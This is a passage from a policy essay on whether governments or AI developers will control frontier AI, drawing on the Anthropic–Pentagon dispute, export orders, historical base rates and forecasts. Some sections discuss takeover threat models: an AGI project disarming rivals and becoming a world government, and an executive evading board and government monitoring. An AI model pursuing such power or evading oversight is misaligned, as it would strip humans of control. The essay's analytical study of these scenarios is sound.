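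The hidden safeguard in Fable, which Anthropic soon replaced with a visible one, was a more ambitious use of the same power. Thompson inferred in Stratechery that Anthropic does not think anyone else should be making leading language models. Anthropic said, more narrowly, that it feared speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Under either explanation, a private company was deciding which of its competitors could use one of the best tools for building AI. Governments have tried to make the same kind of decision with export controls on chips.

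Since June, American officials have had a large say in who gets new models and when. Developers still decide what to build, and they can keep a model for their own use instead of selling it.

However, developers that control access to a model do not necessarily control how it is used. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That would be roughly $2 billion of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. A company can close an account after discovering a breach, but the customer has already benefited from the model.

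Expertise is harder for a government to acquire than access. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official admitted the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because, for specialised government work, "the other model companies are just behind". The Pentagon could wait for rivals to catch up, and by October it had done so. But it would have needed Anthropic's staff to loosen Claude's safeguards or retrain the model.

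Many of those staff joined Anthropic for its safety mission, and the company warned investors that they might leave if they came to feel it was not living up to its values. Giving in could therefore drive staff away, and a government that took the company over would face the same problem. Pentagon officials seem to have understood this. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that they were furious about Amodei's public refusal partly because they thought he was appealing to engineers at rival companies, which could "poison the well" for later dealings with the industry.

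This source of power may not last. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If AI can eventually do most of the work of retraining AI, a government that obtained the weights and enough computers would depend far less on people who might refuse to help.

### Private revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the whole $200 million Pentagon contract was worth little more than a day's revenue.

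This is a weakness in Aschenbrenner's expectation that Washington would deal with AI developers as it deals with Lockheed Martin. Lockheed gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, as the blogger Dubach points out, so it depends on staying on good terms with its main customer. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, nearly as much as Lockheed's $71 billion, but businesses provide about 80% of it, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

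In March, Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars, including hundreds of millions from Pentagon work. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Instead, the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $900 billion, and The Next Web called the commercial consequences so far negligible. Because of Judge Lin's injunction, nobody knows whether Anthropic could have withstood all the measures, but it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

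Shareholders who wanted the contract will find it hard to overrule the company's leaders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and the non-voting shares belong mainly to business partners. This structure makes it easier for the company to keep turning down profitable work, but it also leaves the decision with very few people.

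But Anthropic depends heavily on other companies that do business with the government. Nearly half its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its five largest customers account for about a quarter. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Expensive short-term computing pushed it back to an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, although it had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit.

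With bills this large, a developer can give up one customer but cannot stop selling for long. The June export order, which cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's two best models, therefore threatened the company more than losing the Pentagon's business did. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors similar orders could follow. Anthropic also warned that its views on AI safety might bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Nolan listed possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing.

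### Would technology companies drop the Pentagon?

Patel expects companies to use AI to build and run every product, so a contractor will no longer be able to keep one developer's model away from its military work. If the Pentagon then made large technology companies choose between their AI supplier and a defence contract worth a tiny fraction of their revenue, he thinks most would give up the contract.

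Defence contracts provide a small fraction of the revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The three companies and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which has a ceiling of $9 billion. MeriTalk (2025) reported that the Pentagon had placed $2.7 billion of orders under it, more than two years after awarding it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company each take in more than $280 billion a year. An unofficial tracker, *Consumer-facing tech companies with federal defense contracts*, values Microsoft's defence contracts at $4 billion, Amazon's at $666 million and Google's at $71 million. Even if Microsoft received the full $4 billion in a single year, it would be less than 1.5% of the company's revenue.

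Traditional defence contractors are in a different position. The Pentagon committed a record $521 billion to unclassified contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026). A company like Lockheed would give up almost any supplier to keep its share of that money. Forcing companies to choose between the Pentagon and a supplier would probably split them, with the weapons makers staying with the Pentagon and the largest software and cloud companies tempted to leave.

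Some evidence also suggests that separating Claude from military work is already difficult. In April, four trade associations supported Anthropic in the Washington appeals court. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which the other three joined, explained that companies use Claude to write code at every level of their systems and often cannot tell afterward which lines it wrote. The designation covered how a contractor builds a product as well as what it delivers, so a company had to ask whether it had used Claude in any of its work for the Pentagon. Some of the associations' members had found no workable substitute for particular tasks, and others expected replacing Claude to take at least six months.

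The associations' members include other AI developers, which had their own reason to help because the Pentagon might designate them on similar grounds. In their brief, the groups also argued that forcing a company to alter an "expressive product" like Claude would raise problems under the First Amendment, which would protect every developer's control over its model's behaviour. They warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

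The industry defended Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic's refusal did not keep other companies from taking the work. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and a startup called Reflection AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

This doesn't refute Patel, because nobody had to make the choice he described. Hegseth's boycott would have forced that choice but had no legal effect, and the surviving designation lets Amazon keep selling Claude to ordinary customers. Patel's prediction is about a time when companies can no longer keep such sales separate from their government work.

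These companies would also have to consider more than revenue. Cloud companies that abandoned the Pentagon would still need permits for their data centres and approval for their mergers, and several have their own models, which they could use in place of Claude. A government that depends on a model can also start replacing it before a dispute begins, and has more reason to do so the harder the model is to replace. Patel said that if he were defence secretary, he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms himself, because a military cannot let a contractor switch off something its operations rely on.

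### Could companies outgrow states?

The best-known argument that companies will gain power as states lose it is *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. They described an emerging "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. Outside China, they wrote, a handful of companies control what AI models can do, who can use them and where. They predicted that these companies would largely determine the path of AI for at least a few years, whatever policymakers in Washington or Brussels did.

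The authors gave two main reasons. The first is that governments make rules too slowly. Europe's laws on data protection and digital markets took a decade or more, while AI changes within months. The second is that companies guard their methods and computing power, so only they understand most of what they are building. Suleyman was running a developer, Inflection AI, when he wrote this, so he knew the industry directly but also had a stake in governments taking it seriously as a partner.

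Three years later, the prediction looks about half right. Companies still choose what to build, and Congress still hasn't passed a law for the most advanced models. But in June officials acted quickly under an existing statute, without waiting for Congress. The argument about knowledge has held up better, since Anthropic's own engineers had to build the fix for the Fable jailbreak.

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to attend international summits and sign the agreements, but not to have the rights of states. They thought rules made without the companies would fail. The voluntary accord that six companies reached with the Trump administration in September 2026 resembles this on a national scale, since the firms are parties to the deal as well as subject to it.

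*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, also finds power moving from governments to firms. Machine learning began largely in publicly funded universities, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models Stanford University tracked. The essay compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which had its own army and controlled half of world trade in the early nineteenth century. It says today's companies have less economic and military power than that, but arguably more cultural and political influence.

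The East India Company's history suggests that companies struggle to stay independent of the state. The company governed much of India under a charter from the British state and had 200,000 soldiers, but in 1858, after a rebellion, Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown. Modern developers have no soldiers, and their offices and many of their data centres are within reach of American courts and police.

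They could overcome that disadvantage only if AI itself gave them enough power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered this in a short exploratory note. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what constitution to train it on. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final word, including over changes to the constitution.
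2. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. Forethought calls this a large enough intelligence explosion.
3. The project gets so far ahead that, unless others act quickly, it can automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm its rivals and stop anyone else from catching up.
4. It can then choose to share power or keep it.

How much power developers keep depends on how fast AI progress is, how long it lasts and how far a single project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought says nobody knows these things yet, but that current evidence cannot rule out an extreme case.

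Forethought thinks a company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, which weakens what would seem to be the strongest argument for private power. The government of the company's home country starts with much more force, can monitor what the company is doing, and can take control, or threaten to, once the danger is clear. Forethought therefore expects a private AGI project to end up under government control, in a hurry and without other countries' involvement. It agrees with Aschenbrenner on this point.

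Monitoring is the weak point in a government's control over developers. The government can step in before a company becomes too powerful only if it notices in time, but a developer can use its most capable model internally for months without releasing it. If the government didn't notice, the outcome would depend on who controlled the company. Forethought worries that a chief executive could outmanoeuvre the board or ignore it. Anthropic's trust is meant to guard against something like this, but nobody has tested such an arrangement against a leader who commanded a superintelligent system.

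### Promises under competition

Pressure from rivals may also keep even a very powerful developer from using its power as it once intended. Patel said that a company that devotes computing power to safety research, or slows down so that people can follow what its systems are doing, puts itself at a disadvantage and achieves little unless the others do the same. He gave this as Anthropic's reason for wanting regulation.

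In February 2026, the same month it refused Hegseth's terms, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In November, critics cited that decision in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). More than a thousand people signed the statement within a week.

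In the same month, Anthropic held firm on refusing two military uses but backed down on pausing alone. The refusal left it free to improve its models and sell them to everyone else, whereas pausing alone would have held back its whole business while competitors carried on. This suggests that a developer's intentions survive better when they restrict a small part of what it does. Even so, Anthropic took a risk in refusing Hegseth, since it knew he had threatened penalties.

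Thompson offered another explanation for which intentions last. He believes Anthropic is sincere about safety and thinks this is why it is so effective, because the mission attracts talented researchers and the policies that follow from it usually help the business too. Keeping customers' data helps catch jailbreaks, and he expects the company eventually to train on it. Limiting what Fable would do for rival developers reduced a risk and also hindered competitors. Thompson compared this to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users, often correctly.

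If he is right, a developer's safety commitments are most dependable when they match its commercial interests, and its record in those cases is weak evidence of what it will do when the two conflict. Anthropic gave up revenue when it refused Chinese-linked customers, which counts in its favour. Its refusal to the Pentagon is harder to classify, because it cost the company some business but may also have helped it recruit and keep staff.

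Other developers have written different priorities for their models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

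A model built this way should be less likely to act on its own against the people in charge of it. But keeping humans in control does not determine which humans have control, and if a military customer has it, the model may resist that customer less than a model with firm objections of its own would. Amodei has suggested that companies should write different constitutions and let customers choose between them, an idea Patel likes. But the Pentagon is also a customer, and it would presumably choose the constitution under which the model refuses least.

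Developers have also begun to let outsiders check on them. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

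These arrangements make it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. METR has said that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's research was speeding up. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The company still decides much of what the public learns. Whatever the evaluators publish also reaches the government, so a developer is less likely to get far ahead before officials notice.

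### One refusal or many

When a single developer refuses a use, the customer has to find another supplier. Anthropic's refusal caused a delay of some months. The public also learned from it what the Pentagon was asking for, and Patel praised Anthropic for helping to set a norm against mass surveillance. These effects are real but fall well short of preventing the use.

A refusal by all the leading developers would do more, though how much depends on the task. Patel calculated that having AI check one frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year at early 2026 prices. He expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the cost down to $300 million within two years. The job doesn't need a leading model, so the government could eventually use an older or freely downloadable one. But attacking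 a well-defended computer network may always require something close to the best model available, because the defenders improve too. For work like that, a refusal by the leading companies would remain effective for as long as they stayed ahead.

Getting every leading company to refuse would be harder. If competitors explicitly agreed not to serve a customer, they could face an antitrust case, and each would gain by being the one to break the agreement. They might still reach similar positions separately, especially if engineers who move between them share the same objections. Pentagon officials feared this when Amodei published his refusal. A partial example came in March, when OpenAI obtained a written ban on intentional domestic surveillance after accepting the Pentagon's main clause.

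Patel looked instead to laws and political norms that would forbid the government to use AI for surveillance. If the leading companies jointly refused to allow this use, Congress would have about a year to pass such a law, based on his estimate of how fast other developers catch up.

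## How often have governments controlled important new technologies?

Aschenbrenner and Forethought expect the US government to end up in charge of the first AGI project, mostly for reasons to do with AI itself. Another approach is to start with a base rate, which here is the share of important past technologies that the government controlled, and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about AI. Forecasters often work this way.

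### Counting inventions

A 2024 study estimated a base rate for US government control of new technologies. It used a list of innovations from 1880 to 2023 that the AI policy researcher Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled. The list drew on three groups of technology that might resemble AGI: general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy, as the computer did; ambitious goals that researchers in a serious scientific field had set and achieved; and dual-use technologies, which have civilian and military applications. The list came to 27.5 cases, counting fractions.

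The author counted a government as controlling a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. A joint project with a company counted if the government met that threshold, but regulating a private developer did not. The automobile and the laser scored zero for government control, and the first synthetic virus, made in 2002, scored one. When several groups had developed a technology under different arrangements, the author gave it a fraction, such as 0.33 for the electronic computer.

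The scores added up to 7.7, or 28% of the cases. The cases show no clear decline in government control since the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings. Control was more common during the two world wars and the Cold War (35%) than in peacetime (19%). It was also more common for projects that would cost over a billion dollars in today's economy (38%) than for cheaper ones (24%).

AGI will probably be expensive, and it may arrive during a cold war with China, so the author adjusted for each separately. Giving expensive projects three times the weight of the others raised the figure to 31%. Assuming ten years of cold war followed by mostly peaceful years gave 30%, compared with 20% if the next ten years were peaceful. Combining the two adjustments to get a higher figure would partly count the same evidence twice, because many of the most expensive projects were products of war.

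The sample is too small for any of these figures to be precise. Only eight of the projects were expensive, and the government controlled three of them. Scoring one of those three as private would lower the share to 25% and almost eliminate the gap with cheaper projects. The comparison of war with peace in effect compares 1914–1991 with the years before and after, so something else about that period might explain the difference. The cases are not a random sample, but even if they were, the overall 28% would have a margin of error from about 15% to 47%.

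Readers also disputed how the study scored control. One pointed out that the aeroplane scored zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also scored zero, although the government had started the Human Genome Project, paid for most of it and directed it. The author replied that the Wright brothers, who invented the aeroplane, had no government affiliation at the time, and that the scores were a reasonable approximation on average. A further objection was that, by this standard, AI already counts as private, because the inventors of neural networks had little to do with the government.

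That objection matters a good deal for AI. A score taken at the moment of invention shows that the aeroplane was in private hands in 1903 but leaves out the later years when the military was the industry's main customer. Nobody knows which stage of AGI's development will matter most. It could be a scientific breakthrough or an enormous training run years later, and the author accepted that the study could not settle this.

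The list also included foreign inventions. The automobile of 1886 was German, so the US government's lack of control over it is very weak evidence of how Washington treats American companies.

### The bomb, the telephone and encryption

A score between zero and one does not show how a government got control or how much it controlled. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) claims that every dual-use technology that seriously affects state power has come under government authority in its national-security applications. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because armed forces usually control the equipment they use. Grogan's examples differ greatly in how much the government controlled beyond that equipment.

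The US government controlled nuclear weapons from the start. The Army ran the Manhattan Project with public money, and companies such as DuPont built and operated plants under contract. In 1946 Congress gave a federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. No company had an earlier claim, and fissile material was rare and very hard to make, so the government could keep control by guarding the material.

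*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) groups telecommunications with nuclear weapons and space exploration as technologies in which the state was more involved than it is in AI. The American telephone network differs from nuclear weapons because private companies built it. The government took it over once, in August 1918, under a wartime resolution of Congress, but the companies' managers kept running it and the government gave it back a year later. After that, the government relied mainly on regulation. In 1994 Congress required phone companies to make sure that police with a court order could tap calls on their networks, but did not let officials dictate how the companies designed their equipment. The government left most other uses of the network to the companies and their customers.

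By contrast, the US government lost much of its control over cryptography, the science of secret codes. The National Security Agency had few rivals in the field until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. Meanwhile, the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys, but hardly anyone wanted it. In 2000 the government relaxed most of the export rules.

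Grogan says cryptography followed the same path as the other technologies, but acknowledges that it spread beyond regulators' reach. The NSA still has great influence over how the American government protects its own secrets. But in the 1990s officials tried to control everyone else's encryption, and largely failed.

The US government kept control of nuclear weapons because it had paid for them and could guard a scarce material, but it lost control of encryption because anyone could copy a small program. Today's leading AI developers are more like the telephone companies, since they are a few large private firms with expensive equipment in the United States. If that comparison holds, the government will most likely regulate them and demand access, and it might take them over temporarily during a war. The comparison is weaker for models that anyone can copy.

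### The 2025 workshop

The most careful forecast of a government AGI project is in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025). It comes from a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

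The participants made forecasts about "AIR-10", an AI system that would let leading research teams improve algorithms and model designs ten times as fast. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first such system, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, acquired the finished model, and was free to deploy it.

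The average answer was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and experts 40%. Forecasters with good records have beaten subject experts on questions about the next year or so, which is a weak reason to prefer the lower number. But there is little evidence about who does better over a decade. With so few participants, the gap between the groups could also be due to chance. Participants were very unsure, giving ranges that averaged 11% to 61%.

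They also divided the total by the form the project might take:

- a consortium of several laboratories under government leadership, 14%
- a single private company that signs a contract voluntarily, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- a private project that the government nationalises partway through, 4%
- a private company that the government legally compels to build the system, 3%.

Nationalisation and compulsion together make up about a fifth of the 34%. Participants thought the government would rarely need to force companies to build such a system, because they were already trying to, and that employees might resign if it did. They favoured a consortium partly because the government would not want to choose a single company. But the consortium category covered any project with two or more laboratories, including one the government had nationalised, so coercion could account for more than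 a fifth of the 34%.

Some participants gave low estimates for compulsion because the political climate did not support it. That reason was more plausible in 2025, before Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that the act might also let a president control the distribution of computing power. A government project could then take so much of it that nobody else could train a leading model, even if the government owned no AI companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this.

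Workshop participants also saw a new set of historical cases, covering 35 innovations developed in the United States. The government had led 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of the dual-use ones, 63% of the ambitious scientific goals and 78% of the megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1% of national income), but only 23% of the historically important AI models. Most of these figures are far above the 2024 study's 28%, even though Anderson-Samways worked on both sets of data. Leaving out foreign inventions probably explains part of the difference, and the definitions of control also differed.

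A statistical tool that treated all five groups as equally informative gave a 59% chance of a government-led project. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but most ended close to where they had started. Several thought the government would move too slowly if AIR-10 arrived within a few years, or would rather acquire a finished system from a company.

They had good reason not to go as high as 59%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney expected governments to lead very costly projects because governments have more money than any single private actor. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because companies are already paying for very costly projects. The history of AI is probably a better guide, and companies and universities built most of its important models. Still, the cases cannot narrow the answer much, because they can give anything from 23% to 78%, depending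 on which ones a forecaster considers similar.

### Other forecasts

Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave lower figures. In late 2025, they put the chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a government project at about 11%. In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters put the chance of a takeover of any American AI company or project before 2029 at 20%, whether or not it had anything to do with the first AGI.

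Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi thought a takeover more likely, though the market covered an extra year. On 18 March 2026, three weeks after Hegseth's post, the price implied a 37% chance that the government would take operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 (PredictMarketCap, *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*, 2026). The price later rose to 40%, but Octagon AI (2026) recorded only 419 contracts traded, each worth at most a dollar. In April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later, for no apparent reason. With so little trading, the price deserves little more weight than a handful of individual opinions.

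*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The typical expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, as did forecasters with strong records. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the export controls on Fable and Mythos. The order did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

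### Adjusting for 2026

The 2024 study and the workshop both came before the Pentagon dispute. How far the events of 2026 should move a forecast depends on how much more likely they were if the world was heading for state control than if it was not. As an illustration, someone who starts at a 30% chance of state control and thinks those events were twice as likely if it was coming would move to about 46%.

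If the starting probability of a government-controlled AGI project is 30%, then 300 out of 1,000 possible worlds are heading for one and 700 are not. If events like those of 2026 happen in 60% of the 300 worlds and 30% of the 700, they happen in 180 and 210 worlds respectively, or 390 in total. Since 180 of those 390 worlds are heading for such a project, seeing these events raises its probability from 30% to 46%.

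The same calculation is shorter in odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and evidence that is twice as likely under state control doubles them:

(3 ÷ 7) × 2 = 6 ÷ 7

Odds of 6 to 7 are a probability of 6 in 13, or 46%. Replacing the 60% and 30% with 20% and 10% would give the same result, because only their ratio matters.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Starting from Metaculus's 11% would give about 20%, and starting from the workshop tool's 59% would give 74%.

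Justifying the likelihood ratio is much harder than doing the arithmetic. Hegseth's threat of compulsion and Lutnick's sudden export order are what one would expect from a government willing to take charge of AI development. But the Pentagon also turned to Anthropic's competitors, and the Commerce Department settled for concessions. Officials who can get so much without running a project have less reason to start one. A sensible person could therefore think the year's events were about equally likely whether or not the world is heading for state control, and stay at 30%. Someone who thought them half as likely if it is would go down to 18%.

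The same administration issued the ultimatum, the supply-chain designation and the export order against the same company. After the ultimatum, the other two were less surprising, so they add less evidence. Doubling the odds separately for each step, which would raise a 30% probability to 77%, would therefore overstate the evidence. The Kalshi price needs no adjustment for the ultimatum or the designation, because the traders already knew about both.

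### Running a project and deciding its uses

All this concerns who will run the first AGI project or whether the government will take over an AI company. Who decides most of what people do with AI is a separate question, and the workshop's strict definition helps show why.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave two examples that would not count as a government-led project. In one, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can stop it at any time, but never does. In the other, the government stays out of training, but a law makes companies hand over a copy of any model with certain military abilities. Officials would have great power in both cases. The remaining 66% in the workshop's forecast therefore includes scenarios in which the government blocks releases, chooses who gets access, or takes a finished model for its own use, so it is not the chance that developers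 get their way.

The 34% includes some scenarios in which companies still decide a lot. A contractor could build AIR-10 under government direction, give the government a copy and keep one for itself. The government would decide when training stopped and how to use its own copy, while the company might sell access to millions of customers on terms it chose. GPS works a little like this. The American military runs the satellites and could degrade or switch off the signal, but it doesn't control what most drivers, farmers and phone makers do with it.

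A historical count could also miss cases where a government gains control gradually. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the government might come to control AI developers, argued that a new Manhattan Project was not a realistic model because the AI industry has more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicted that the government would instead add controls step by step in response to national-security concerns. Each step might take some decisions away from developers without ever giving officials half of the important ones, the threshold used in the 2024 study.

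A government can own part of a company without controlling it. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The public would share in the industry's profits, but a 5% shareholder can rarely overrule a company's management.

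The Forecasting Research Institute's question about restricting a release is closer to the issue of who controls how people use AI. But none of these forecasts estimates the probability that the government will make a developer permit a particular use, or that it will forbid one use of a model without restricting its other uses.

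## Does the answer change across countries and when models can be copied?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the United States, where several leading developers are based. China also has leading developers, but its officials have more ways to direct them. Most other governments have no leading developers to direct. Some models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone with suitable computers can download the trained parameters and run them, whatever the developer or its government later decides.

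Even the American government does not act as a single party, and officials who want to punish a developer may have colleagues who rely on it. In June 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products as a supply-chain risk, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic had also placed engineers inside the agency.

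### Washington and Beijing

In 2025 the Trump administration mostly helped developers. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to spend up to $500 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure by 2029. In May the administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. It turned to coercion in 2026, with Hegseth's ultimatum in February and Lutnick's export order in June.

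The Cairo Review essay calls the result soft nationalisation and predicts that it will proceed in stages. Officials would first ask for information about models, then attach conditions to their release, and then move some development into classified settings. They would seriously consider seizing a company only if these steps failed or a crisis struck.

Chinese officials started with more control. They can require developers to register their models, and they can review the models' security, allocate computing power and give developers instructions through Communist Party channels. Rules from 2023 also require the output of generative AI to fit "core socialist values". DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, complies by censoring subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). By contrast, Trump's July 2025 order on ideological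 neutrality covers only the models that federal agencies buy.

Beijing also has reasons to hold back. Its best developers are mostly private companies that need scarce engineers, foreign users and room to experiment. A law passed in 2025 reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering".

China's recently proposed export rules show how differently the two governments can use the same kind of law. In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The proposal they published on 16 October was milder. It covers 23 AI technologies but would leave most AI technology freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip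 on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry's spokesperson said China would ban the export of AI techniques for generating malicious code and restrict others, such as AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities.

Under the proposal, installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, while letting foreigners use it through a website or app would not. Lutnick did nearly the opposite in June, when he restricted foreigners' use of models whose weights stayed on the provider's servers.

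China also invited public comments for a month, whereas Lutnick wrote privately to one company. But part of the Chinese policy took effect immediately. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or let its owner come under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by issuing a notice.

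Six days later, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The same account said AI companies could go on selling their products "as usual" (Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The speed suggests that Beijing did not want to hold these companies back. But it now has a record of who receives which technology, which would help if it later wanted to refuse a transfer.

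Nationalisation would add more to the government's power over AI in the United States than in China. American officials have blocked models and influenced who gets them, but no law clearly lets them choose what a developer trains or force it to remove a model's refusal to do certain tasks. Ownership would give them that power, along with the model weights. It would also lead to disputes over compensation, liability and the Constitution, and researchers could still resign.

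In China, state ownership would mostly formalise control that officials already have, and it might drive away the engineers who make the companies useful. The Cairo Review essay expects Beijing to consider harder measures if, for example, an indispensable developer resisted guidance or a military crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and more party involvement first. The essay describes no open Chinese dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so it is hard to tell how much Chinese developers get their way in private.

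### States without a leading developer

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from these two countries, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper examines what other countries, which it calls "dependent states", can do about this.

A dependent state still controls its own market. It can ban a model, fine its developer or set conditions for selling it. The European Union can do all three under its AI Act, which prohibits some uses, puts safety and transparency duties on riskier systems and applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training material, among other duties, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or order a model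 off the European market. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion if it kept up its third-quarter revenue for a year.

A threat of that size can change how a company tests and documents its models. Singh and Reuel expect many companies to follow European standards everywhere because a single set of procedures is simpler. But Europe cannot make an American developer build a model or keep offering it, and a company can stay out if it finds the conditions too burdensome. The act also exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the Pentagon's.

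Dependent states can also lose access to a model because of a dispute they have no part in. In June 2026, European businesses and government users lost access to Fable and Mythos because of a US government order to Anthropic. They had no warning and usually no contractual remedy. Getting the models through a large cloud provider did not help. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

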